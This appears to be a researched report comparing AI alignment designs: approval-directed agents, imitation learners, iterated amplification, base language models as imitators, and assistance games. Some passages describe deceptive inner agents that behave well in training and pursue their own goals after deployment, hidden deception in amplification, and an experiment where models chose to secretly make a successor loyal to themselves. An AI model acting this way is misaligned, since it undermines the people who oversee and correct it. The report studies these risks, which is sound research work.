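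Byrnes thinks that people already have a motive of this kind. A man might be proud of being honest because someone he greatly admires values honesty. He would love to have her approval, but he wouldn't trick her into thinking him honest, because he imagines her being appalled by the plan, even if the trick might win her approval later. Byrnes concludes that something like approval-direction can work in a powerful general intelligence. A reader objected that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes offers no method for building such a motive into an AI, and he concedes that other considerations may lead the man to cheat anyway.

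### Three kinds of act-based agent

Approval-directed agents are one of three kinds of act-based agent, which differ in what they have to predict about the user.

| Kind | Action it takes | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | The one the user would most approve of | Her ratings |
| Imitation learner | The one the user would tell it to take | Her choice |
| Narrow value learner | The one the user would prefer it to take | Her immediate aims |

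Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts a narrow value learner with a more ambitious system that learns what people want in the very long term. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, the ambitious system could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. A narrow value learner learns, for example, that Anna is trying to get an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and helps her get it. It may correct what she would recognize as mistakes, but it won't replace her plans with very different ones on the theory that they would serve her deeper values better.

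A narrow value learner is the act-based agent closest to an assistance game, since it has beliefs about what the person wants. A θ that covered only her immediate aims could describe those beliefs. But "narrow value learning" has no settled definition. Rohin Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as learning to produce desired behaviour in some domain, which is broad enough to include approval-directed agents.

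An agent may be unable to learn people's immediate aims without also learning something about their ultimate values. A reader asked Shah how an agent could judge the relative value of two resources in a new situation without knowing roughly what people would ultimately use them for. Shah agreed that the agent would need some idea of people's ultimate values, such as that they don't want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering. He expects the agent to use this knowledge to work out their narrower aims, but not to be able to turn it into a function to maximize.

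The boundary between narrow and broad preferences is also unclear. A chess player may prefer to castle, to keep her bishop, to win the game, to gain respect by winning and to live a fulfilling life. Christiano admits that he doesn't know exactly where in this range the important differences lie. Short-term preferences can also be well considered. A strong chess program makes a first guess at the best next move and a better one after searching thousands of continuations. Act-based agents are supposed to follow something like the better guess, meaning what the user would want next if she had a long time to think.

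All three kinds have only as much foresight as their user, so Christiano wants the user to be roughly the intellectual peer of her AI systems. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds. She may need several days to evaluate a decision that a system makes in seconds, and she can get help from other act-based agents or delegate the evaluation to people she trusts. If people cannot understand how an action helps them, the agent won't take it. He intends the arrangement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today.

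Narrow value learners may be able to do more than this limit suggests. Christiano points out that people have useful short-term aims, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their AI systems. An agent could use all its ingenuity to pursue these aims and leave people in control of the results. It would need a reliable idea of what "control" means, but it would not have to settle every hard question about human values.

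### The two designs in the office-supplies game

The paperclips-and-staples game shows what approval-direction can gain and lose. The two cases below are this report's own illustrations, not experimental results. They use the rewards defined by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and count only what the robot makes.

In the first case, θ is 1/6, so the person mostly wants staples, and both designs have this right. But she wrongly believes that the machine wastes half its output when set to make 90 staples, so she expects 45 staples, worth 45 × 5/6 = 37.5 to her. She rates that setting at 37.5, the even split at 50 and the 90-paperclip setting at 15. The approval-directed agent predicts these ratings perfectly and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her. An assistance agent that has a correct model of the machine makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 to her.

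The assistance agent does better because it knows more about the machine. If she had been right about the waste, its choice would have earned only 37.5. An assistance agent that wasn't sure whether the machine worked would gain 25 by making staples if it did and lose 12.5 if it didn't. It would therefore make staples whenever it thought the machine had more than a one-in-three chance of working, even if it thought she was probably right. The approval-directed agent would make the even split in all these cases, unless she would change her mind after thinking about the question at length. If an hour's thought would lead her to test the machine, she would rate staples at 75 and the two designs would agree.

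In the second case, θ is 0.9, so she strongly prefers paperclips, but she makes two staples out of habit. The assistance agent interprets the staples by the rule from the earlier example, estimates θ at 1/6 and makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.1 = 9 to her. An approval-directed agent with an accurate predictor expects that she would rate 90 paperclips highest once she thought about it, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 90 × 0.9 = 81 to her.

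| Case | Assistance agent | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong about the machine | 90 staples: 75 | 50 of each: 50 |
| She makes staples out of habit | 90 staples: 9 | 90 paperclips: 81 |
| The approval predictor learned from the same habit | 90 staples: 9 | 90 staples: 9 |

The approval-directed agent does better in the second case only because its predictor is accurate. If programmers trained the predictor on the assumption that she approved of whatever she made, it would rate staples highest and the agent would earn 9. If the assistance agent could see her considered ratings, it could infer that θ was 0.9 and make paperclips too. Her habit would mislead either agent that treated her behaviour as an accurate sign of what she wanted.

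### Whether approval is easier to predict than values

Christiano claims that a crude model of people is enough to rule out catastrophes, though this depends on how well act-based agents can predict people. He also thinks that an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what people want would, in many cases, still consult the user and avoid manipulating her, which would let her correct its remaining errors.

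Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected that a system trained to predict people might learn the wrong general rule. In Christiano's account of the objection, the system might conclude that people take and approve of the actions that maximize some "utility". If its version of utility, or its assumptions about probability and decision-making, differed from theirs, it might kill its users because the rule favoured doing so. Suppose Anna has given high ratings whenever her robot made the kitchen tidier. The rule "she approves of whatever keeps the kitchen tidy" fits all her ratings, but it also implies that she would approve if the robot locked her out to keep the kitchen tidy.

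Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being. He thought the important question was how hard it would be for the system to detect that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that the mistake may look obvious to people only because they are human, but he stood by his claim. In his 2014 essay, he had argued that even a weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him.

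GPT-4's ability to tell good outcomes from bad, which Barnett used in his argument, gives Christiano some support. But Ryan Carey, another alignment researcher, argued in response to Christiano that an agent that searches for the highest predicted rating needs more than a predictor that is usually right. A roughly correct predictor may be good enough for an agent choosing among the sorts of things people normally do, but an agent that searches a much wider range of actions may find one that the predictor wrongly rates very highly. For example, if a predictor badly overrated one action in a million, an agent that picked actions at random would hardly ever take that action, but one that compared all million and took the highest-rated would take it every time. Internal approval-direction would help if it stopped the agent from searching this way, but it requires predictions about Hugh's approval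 of the search itself.

The researcher Wei Dai questioned whether approval-direction avoids the difficulty of modelling people. An assistance agent needs a model of how a person's values and mistakes produce her behaviour. Dai pointed out that an approval-directed agent must also learn, or have its designers specify, what it means for her to consider an action "at length", starting from a model of her as she is now. He therefore didn't find it obvious that approval-direction was much more robust, though he leaned towards Christiano's approach overall, partly because he understood it better.

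The researcher he was answering replied that the designs differ in what happens when the model is wrong. In his view, an agent that does what a predictor recommends at each step may perform poorly if the predictor is bad, but it is unlikely to work against people. He also thought a learning system could learn from examples to reproduce the person's considered ratings, without having to locate her inside its model of the world.

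Christiano says that a formal definition of approval would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection". He prefers to avoid this by training on the judgements of real people who have had time to think and help from AI systems. They might have about a week, and he calls it a big open question whether they would then be well enough informed. Imagining a longer reflection raises a different problem, because someone who thought for long enough might stop caring about the real world or decide that she was living in a simulation. Christiano therefore suggests predicting what a person would say after a few hours at her desk under completely normal conditions.

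## Imitation learning

An imitation learner predicts which action a person would take and then takes it, whereas an approval-directed agent predicts how the person would rate each action. Imitation learning needs only records of what someone did in various situations, not ratings or a reward function.

Copying is often the easiest way to program a machine, because people can demonstrate skills that they couldn't write down as rules. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) describe an early example in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. ALVINN, a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon University, learned to turn camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America. Christiano (2016) argues in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning is imitation under other names. For example, translation systems copy human translators, and object recognition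 systems copy the people who label the pictures.

Osa and colleagues use "imitation learning" for both inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and the direct copying of behaviour, which they call "behavioural cloning". The imitation learners in Christiano's act-based family are behavioural cloners.

### Fitting a policy to a person

Let π(a | s) be the probability that a policy gives to action a in situation s. The records list the situations s₁, s₂ and so on, with the action the person took in each. Training looks for the policy with the smallest log-loss:

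L(π) = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Each term is close to zero if the policy gives a high probability to what the person did, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose Anna made coffee on eight of ten mornings and tea on the other two. If the policy gives coffee the probability p every morning, its loss is −8 log p − 2 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, this gives:

| Probability of coffee | Log-loss |
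|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.93 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.29 |

The best value is 0.8, which matches how often she made coffee. The trained robot therefore makes coffee on about four mornings in five. A robot that inferred from the same records that she preferred coffee and then maximized her reward would make it every morning. But if she made both teas on Sundays and the policy's input includes the day of the week, the policy can predict all ten mornings perfectly and reduce its loss to zero.

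Anna's liking for coffee is not in the formula, but it affected what she did on those ten mornings, and her actions shaped the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights may encode a lot about her tastes, because that information helps predict what she does. But the objective measures only how closely the policy resembles her, so it treats her tastes and her mistakes alike. If she made tea on one of those mornings only because she opened the wrong tin, the policy is trained to imitate that too.

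A robot that copied Anna too literally would drink the coffee itself. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano avoids this by imagining a user who operates the AI by remote control. The records then show how Anna uses the robot's arms and wheels to get what she wants. A faithful copy also repeats her mistakes, so if she would serve herself the spoiled oysters, the robot serves them too.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar et al., 2019) compares designs by drawing which variables affect which others, including what an agent controls and what determines its score. In its diagram of supervised learning, the usual way to train an imitator, no arrow leads from the system's answer to the correct answer used to score it, so the system has no incentive to influence the correct answer. The paper adds that act-based agents share this structure.

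The structure can fail if the correct answer arrives after the system has acted. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a stock-price predictor so widely trusted that its forecast of zero bankrupts the company and so comes true. Anna's robot would have a milder version of this problem if it kept training on what she drank after it served her. She might drink whatever it gave her, which would make its predictions correct regardless of her preferences.

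### Inferring a reward from the same records

IRL uses the same records to estimate a reward function and then plans with it. The two methods can behave very differently in situations the records do not cover.

Suppose Anna steers the robot from the kitchen to her study many times. She always takes the 6-metre hall, although the way across the rug is only 2 metres. A third route, through the garden, is 9 metres. An IRL system might assume that she loses 1 point for each metre and an extra c points for crossing the rug. Her choices imply that 2 + c is at least 6, so c is at least 4.

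One day, boxes block the hall. Anna would move them, but none of the imitator's examples include a blocked hall, so the log-loss doesn't determine what it does. It will probably head for the hall as usual and get stuck at the boxes. The IRL robot plans a new route, crossing the rug if its estimate of c is below 7 and going through the garden if the estimate is above 7. Anna's choices fit estimates on both sides of 7, an instance of a general limit on recovering rewards from behaviour. If the garden route crosses a flower bed, the robot drives over the flowers, because the reward function it inferred has no term for them.

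Inferring the costs or constraints behind a person's behaviour can help a machine handle cases the person did not demonstrate. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose builders estimated the costs of different footsteps from an expert's demonstrations, which let the robot plan its steps on different terrain. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) reports a driving experiment in which every demonstration turned left or right. An idealized imitator that could reproduce each demonstrated policy and pick the best one for a new task could not drive straight, but a method that inferred safety constraints from the same demonstrations could. The experimenters supplied the reward for the new task, so the result shows that inferred constraints can carry over to new tasks but does not test whether inferred rewards would.

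### Why copying might be safe

The imitator does not search for new plans, which is why it got stuck at the boxes and also the main reason to expect it to be safe. Ryan Carey's objection to approval-directed agents was that an agent comparing a million actions would find the one that its predictor badly overrated. An imitator can make a similar error, such as giving a disastrous action a probability of one in a million when a person would never take it, but it would take that action only about once in a million choices.

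Christiano thinks the main advantage of a copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, add that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a very bad imitation of a person, and training pushes imitators towards accuracy.

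This argument depends on the imitator's abilities staying close to human abilities. No one has ever had the power to take over the world, so history contains little evidence about what people would do with it.

Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that imitators would be dangerous, most of which involve some part of the system taking control of its behaviour. In one, by Krueger, the system models someone's actions as "achieve this goal optimally" because that is a simpler description than "achieve it as a person would". This resembles Yudkowsky's worry that a predictor might learn the wrong rule about people. Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule has to fit all the training data, and that nobody has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of achieving it.

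Another argument is that a goal-directed agent could form inside the network, imitate people well during training so that training doesn't change it, and pursue its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter adapt this argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, whose examples involve reinforcement learning. They reply first that the agent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its current answers affect what it can do later, but predicting people requires neither belief. Second, during training the agent could do nothing useful except pass on a prediction made by another part of the network. This adds nothing to accuracy, so training would tend to repurpose the agent's weights. They concede that the second reply is not conclusive.

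### The limits of mimicry

A system trained to imitate a person is usually about as capable as that person. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go master, started from a network that copied human moves, but its designers then improved it by rewarding wins.

Small errors can also compound. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites a result by Ross and Bagnell for tasks of T steps. Suppose the imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in situations the demonstrator would meet. The chance that it makes at least one is then at most Tε. A single mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it might get every remaining step wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with about 0.1 if the imitator could recover after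 each one.

An imitator of people also copies their pursuit of goals. Hubinger points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that a system could acquire agency just by imitating a human who already has it. Yudkowsky has argued that any imitator able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might discover that gaining control over people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that a network can plan without acting on the plan. For example, part of it could work out which emails would get a factory built without any emails being sent.

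That reply covers planning inside the network. But an imitator that controls an email account sends an email when it predicts that Anna would. It then pursues her goal about as well as she would, even if the goal is to ruin her brother-in-law, and although the goal was not part of its training objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous.

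Christiano's main argument against mimicry concerns machines that cannot do a task the way people do it. In his example, a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the person does. If it fails on a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that both do the same thing on a given trial is 0.05q, so the best mimic fails every time. Christiano finds that always failing is also best on other natural measures, such as how hard it is to tell the robot and the person apart.

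The person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which she never does herself. Christiano concludes that nobody can guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would do, or should want to. He suggests going back to maximizing either an inferred reward, as in IRL, or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce what the person intended. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he looks for a way to combine imitation and approval. He thinks approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems powerful enough to copy people.

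### Asking when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that can ask the person it imitates to act instead. It begins with a large set of models of how she might behave and updates their probabilities as it watches her. At each step it takes the most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These lowest values usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks her to act.

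Suppose three plausible models remain, with coffee probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the rest on tea. The robot uses the lowest probability for each drink, so it makes coffee with probability 0.7 and tea with probability 0.1, and lets Anna choose with the remaining probability of 0.2. As the models' predictions converge, it lets her choose less often.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, and that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person acting throughout remains unlikely with the imitator acting. This holds even in a world that never restarts, where a driver who crashes can't start over. But as an event becomes less likely under the person, the upper bound on its probability under the imitator falls much more slowly.

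A test of the design simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the agent's usual pattern. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

The guarantee holds only if the imitator's set of models includes an exact model of the demonstrator. The simulation was built to meet this condition, but Cohen and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic for real people. The designers must also choose a good threshold for how improbable a model can be before the imitator ignores it. If all the remaining models make the same mistake, the imitator makes it too, without asking the demonstrator.

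### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification aims to exceed the demonstrator's abilities while still training only by imitation. In the imitative version, as Hubinger describes it, a person answers questions with the help of a model, M. Hubinger calls this combination Amp(M), and M is trained to imitate it. The person then works with the improved M, which makes the combination more capable, and the training repeats.

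Suppose the person can't answer a hard question alone but can divide it into five easier ones for M. At first, M has learned only to answer as one person would. After one round of perfect imitation, it answers as a person with five such helpers would, making six people in all. After two rounds, each of the five helpers has five helpers, for a total of 31 people, and after six rounds there are 19,531. The limit of this process is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an unending tree of people who consult one another. In every round, M is trained to match answers that a person gave with M's help, and it gets no reward.

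Hubinger notes several points of dispute. The people in the tree could carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, so the limit might not be safe. Some problems may need flashes of insight that can't be divided into smaller questions. Training may also produce a model that does something other than imitate and might learn to hide it. He proposes that a person inspect each new model with help from an earlier version, but admits that a deceptive model might still go undetected. He would also like to verify that the model judges an answer only by a fixed standard, such as its closeness to HCH, and not by its consequences. A model that judged answers by their consequences might give simpler and less useful ones, because these would make the person consulting it easier to predict.

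### Language models as imitators

The largest imitators are pretrained language models, also called base models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. For them, the situation in the log-loss is the text so far, and the action is what comes next. People wrote much of that text, and predicting it often requires modeling someone's goals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model writes that David gives her a lukewarm reference, which expresses David's goal.

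According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, so talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story. When they gave Claude Opus 4 an opening thought about not revealing its "secret goal", the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that its later training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. But the opening thought already assumed a secret goal, so the test shows only where the model found one to fit the character.

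Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views of what lies behind the Assistant. On one view, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons, which people often picture as a monster, or "shoggoth", wearing a mask. On the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

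A training experiment offers some evidence about whose goals the models follow. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One version's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

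The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two actions to choose from. In one scenario, the model must design its own successor and can make the successor loyal to its developers or, secretly, to itself. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second.

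| What the model read about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on questions they did not cover, while the documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over to other questions. Some of the difference remained after the models were later trained to be helpful assistants. On the first set of questions, when prompted for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

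Pretraining gave no reward for either action, yet changing about 1 per cent of the pretraining text changed the models' choices a great deal. This suggests that on these questions the models were copying AI characters from that text, and it would be surprising if a fixed goal of the network's own drove the choices. But each question was a single choice between two written options, so the answers show how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, not what the model would pursue over a long task. The answers also cannot rule out the masked agent, which might play whichever character the text had made most likely.

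## Whether the assistance game aligns values or intent

The robot in an assistance game receives the person's own reward. The game can be seen as giving the robot her values, or as giving it the aim of serving her, whatever her values turn out to be. These two descriptions lead to different expectations about a robot that is wrong about her values.

### Apples and oranges

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In his example, A goes shopping for apples because it believes H likes them, but H would rather have oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants, even though buying apples isn't what H wants.

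Philosophers describe this ambiguity with the terms de dicto ("of what is said") and de re ("of the thing"). If A wants what H wants de dicto, it wants whatever fits the description "what H wants". If A wants it de re, A wants some particular thing that H wants, such as oranges. Christiano's shopper wants the right thing only de dicto, whereas a machine that was obsessed with oranges and had never heard of H would want it only de re.

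Christiano chose the de dicto reading because the de re reading would bring in problems, such as correcting the AI's moral and psychological errors, that he considers less urgent and expects to need different techniques. He grants that a broader definition would also be defensible. On his definition, trying to do what H wants includes trying to find out what H wants. A should decide whether to ask about the fruit by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how sure A is of H's preference and how annoying the question would be. A can also misjudge whether to ask and still be aligned.

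He had earlier used "the alignment problem" for the problem of building AI systems that share human preferences or values. By his interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he was calling his narrower property "intent alignment". "Value alignment" usually means that the AI's objective matches what is good by the person's values.

### Two readings of the 2016 paper

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present their game as a formal definition of "the value alignment problem". They write that an autonomous system needs to align its values with those of the people around it, and that the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward. They end by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". These statements suggest that the robot comes to have the person's values.

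The same paper also supports the intent reading. Its robot has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human, and it gets better at this as it learns her reward function. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that estimates the human's reward function and adopts it as its own. Later descriptions, such as *AssistanceZero* (2025), keep both the shared reward and the assistant's uncertainty about it.

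Their best-known example, the robot that shouldn't want coffee, supports the intent reading less than it seems to, because it combines two mistakes. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that copies someone's morning routine by washing its own face and trying to drink coffee, and he called the correction a minor tweak. Designers could make that correction by giving the robot the goal that Anna has coffee, but that goal is still de re.

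| The robot's goal | While it thinks Anna likes coffee | Once it learns that she has always preferred tea |
|---|---|---|
| To drink coffee | Drinks coffee | Drinks coffee |
| That Anna has coffee | Brings her coffee | Brings her coffee |
| That Anna has what she wants | Brings her coffee | Brings her tea |

An assistance game gives the robot the goal in the last row. Until the robot learns something new, it behaves just like the robot whose goal is for Anna to have coffee.

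The value reading has its own difficulty, which is that the robot may not rank the alternatives as the person does. On the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell suggested that two perfectly rational agents with full information have aligned values if they rank the alternatives in the same way. The office-supplies robot can fail this test. Suppose the person's θ is 0.49 and she makes two staples, as an expert who ignored the robot would. The robot concludes that θ averages 1/4. It ranks 90 staples first (worth 67.5 by its estimate), the even split second (50) and 90 paperclips last (22.5). She would put the even split first, at 50, ahead of the staples at 45.9 and the paperclips at 44.1. The robot's payoff is still her reward and it is still trying to maximize it, so it has the right intent, but its ranking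 differs from hers because its belief about θ is inaccurate.

Hadfield-Menell raised a puzzle about bounded agents that is also a problem for the intent reading. Suppose a chess program playing on your behalf correctly recognizes a win but can look only three moves ahead, so it has to compare unfinished positions by a rule of thumb. If someone chose that rule badly or maliciously, the program will play badly for you even though it has the right goal. Someone could then replace the search with a table that lists the move the program would make in every position but contains no goal. Hadfield-Menell said that he could write down many mathematical properties of such systems but did not know which to call partial value alignment. It is no easier to define what it would mean for them to be "trying to win for you."

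### What certainty does to the difference

In the fruit example, suppose the right fruit is worth 1 to H, the wrong fruit is worth 0, and the annoyance of being asked a question subtracts 0.1. An assistance robot that assigns a probability of 0.7 to H wanting apples expects a value of 0.7 from buying apples and 0.9 from asking first, so it asks. If H answers "oranges", it buys oranges. A robot that has adopted "H gets apples" as its own goal expects 1 from buying apples and 0.9 from asking first, so it doesn't ask, and it would buy apples whatever H answered.

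Once the assistance robot's probability for apples passes 0.9, the question is no longer worth its cost and both robots simply buy apples. The general reason is visible in the sum that the assistance robot maximizes:

Σ b(θ) · R(a, θ)

If the belief b puts all its probability on a single value, θ̂, the sum reduces to R(a, θ̂), which is also what a robot that had adopted θ̂ as its own goal would maximize. While the assistance robot remains certain, the two robots score every action the same way, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their choices inside the game.

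This is harmless if θ̂ is right. If it is wrong, the robot is still aligned by Christiano's definition, but H will keep getting apples no matter what she says. The same collapse explains why a robot defers less as its uncertainty shrinks.

The two robots can also act the same way while the assistance robot is still quite unsure of θ. The office-supplies robot acts on its average estimate of θ because it has one turn left and no further chance to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is the best policy in any game where the robot learns first and then acts alone. Uncertainty therefore makes the de dicto robot act differently from the de re one only if the robot can still learn something in time to use it.

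Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot with a long future would have strong reason to learn more before it settled on anything. If it had a billion years ahead, a thousand of them would be only a millionth of the total, so it would be worth spending them to learn one more fact about the reward if that fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the rest. This is a good reply to the worry that the robot will act too soon. It doesn't help if the robot interprets the evidence by a false rule, because more evidence may then make it more confident in the wrong answer.

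### What θ stands for

What designers take θ to be determines whether a robot that maximizes the reward fixed by θ has a person's values. Suppose Anna, in a rage, tells her robot to send an insulting letter to her neighbour.

If θ encodes the task Anna has set, the robot sends the letter. It is then aligned with her intent in a narrow sense, and the game involves few of her values. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that he prefers to model narrow tasks by leaving the person's reward function as it is and changing the robot's surroundings and abilities. A robot that can only design computer chips doesn't need to know Anna's views on neighbours, so its best policy is to learn only the part of θ that affects chips.

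If θ encodes her lasting preferences, including her wish to stay on good terms with her neighbors, the robot may keep the letter until morning. It is then doing what she wants overall, which may differ from "what she wants it to do", the phrase Christiano's definition uses. The two match if θ also includes how much she minds having her instructions ignored.

A critic of Christiano's definition pointed out that it would count an AI as aligned with someone if it tried to do what she wanted, even if a mistaken view of her own values led her to want something harmful. Christiano replied that by "want" he meant an idealization that is hard to define, and that adding "truly" would not change his meaning. He was willing to call his subject "de dicto value alignment" where more precision was needed. That label fits an assistance game in which θ stands for the human's lasting preferences, because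 the robot tries to serve her values, whatever they are, without needing to know them.

The drawback of this choice is that Anna may not know θ herself. In 2019, Hadfield-Menell said that θ was closer to what moral philosophers call welfare than to what people usually mean by preferences. In 2021, he added that the link between such a θ and a person's behaviour might be incredibly complicated, and that it might no longer be reasonable to assume that she observes θ at the start. He and Lawrence Chan had relaxed this assumption in the assistive multi-armed bandit, in which the person discovers her preferences by trying things. If someone comes from a society without tea or coffee, her first choice of drink reveals little about what she likes, and an assistant that treated it as her settled preference would serve her badly. It may do better by first helping her find out what she likes.

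Hadfield-Menell also suggested that θ might be how someone feels from day to day. Anna knows her mood and acts on it, so her behaviour is good evidence of θ, and today her mood favours the letter. But the game assumes that θ never changes, which he said is wrong for moods.

If θ encodes morality, the robot refuses to send a cruel letter even if Anna would never regret it. Its de dicto aim is then to do whatever is right, and her behaviour is only evidence about that, perhaps poor evidence. Such a robot could be aligned with the correct values and still work against Anna. By Christiano's definition it would be misaligned with her, unless she wants it, in his idealized sense of "wants", to do what is right.

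θ does not have to encode a value at all. In the version that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the person privately observes "a latent state of the world". That could be a fact, such as whether the neighbour has already apologized. Results about how private information passes from one player to the other hold in either case, so they cannot show whether the robot is learning someone's values.

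### A goal that refers to someone else

Steven Byrnes reads most CIRL papers as describing an ordinary goal-seeking system whose goal is "the human gets what they want". He compares it with a system whose goal is to make a racing car go as fast as possible. The first system studies which foods a person likes and how she responds to new experiences, just as the second studies how an engine responds to different fuels. Byrnes sees little fundamental difference, except that the goal of helping the person does not seem to produce dangerous subgoals, such as disabling an off switch.

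Rohin Shah broadly agreed, but placed CIRL between systems that maximize a known utility function, which are plainly goal-directed, and systems that maximize no simple function, which are not. The assistance robot has a goal, but it gets the content of that goal from another agent.

The comparison with the car supports the idea that the game treats a person's values as something to know about, like the properties of an engine, but it doesn't hold for how the system can correct its mistakes. Hadfield-Menell argues that a machine with the wrong physics can recover, because its observations will contradict it. Observation alone can't correct mistakes about values in the same way. A pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts what someone will do next might be the anticipation of ice cream, or it might trigger a tic she would love to be rid of. Observation can establish that the pattern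 causes the behaviour, but deciding whether it represents a goal takes a further assumption about what counts as one.

Byrnes's main doubt was how anyone could ensure that an AI had the goal of giving people what they want, rather than a substitute that would diverge from it in unfamiliar situations. Shah took this as a criticism of the principle, put forward by Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. Shah said that an AI that maps behaviour to preferences inaccurately will learn some other goal, possibly with catastrophic results.

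Shah's answer covers an error in the robot's beliefs, but Byrnes's question also allows for an error in its motivation. A robot that wrongly believes Anna likes apples will change its shopping when she corrects it, if it can still learn. A robot that wants to hear her say thank you will use the same correction to earn more thanks. The two may behave identically until flattery earns more thanks than help does. The assistance game rules out the second robot by definition, but this does not give a designer a way to avoid building one.

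### If every approach is an assistance game

Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, argues that all the methods he surveys can be described as CIRL games. The methods differ in how the person conveys her reward and how the AI responds. In inverse reward design, the AI treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a person picks the winner.

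| Approach | What the person does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Performs the task nearly optimally | Infers her reward and maximizes it |
| Inverse reward design | Writes a reward function suited to some test situations | Infers a range of possible true rewards and avoids risks |
| Learning from preferences | Chooses between two samples of behaviour | Picks informative pairs and updates its estimate of the reward |
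| Imitation learning | Demonstrates the behaviour she wants | Copies it |
| Iterated amplification | Breaks tasks into parts and combines the answers | Imitates this, round after round |
| Debate | Judges the arguments | Argues, and learns from the verdicts |

Assistance and act-based designs still differ even if an imitator counts as playing an assistance game. Carroll describes the imitator as copying the person on the assumption that this will lead to high reward for her, but the imitator need not assume this. It is trained to match her actions, and the assumption belongs to whoever chose that training objective. Her reward is used only when an analyst scores the result.

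An assistance game can therefore be a way of scoring AI systems or a design for building them. As a way of scoring, it calculates how much reward the person gets from any pair of policies, one for the person and one for the machine. It could score approval-directed agents as easily as imitators. As a design, it requires the machine to weigh possible values of θ and choose what is best for the person on average across them. Carroll's unification holds for the scoring, so a method's place in his list doesn't show what motivates the AI.

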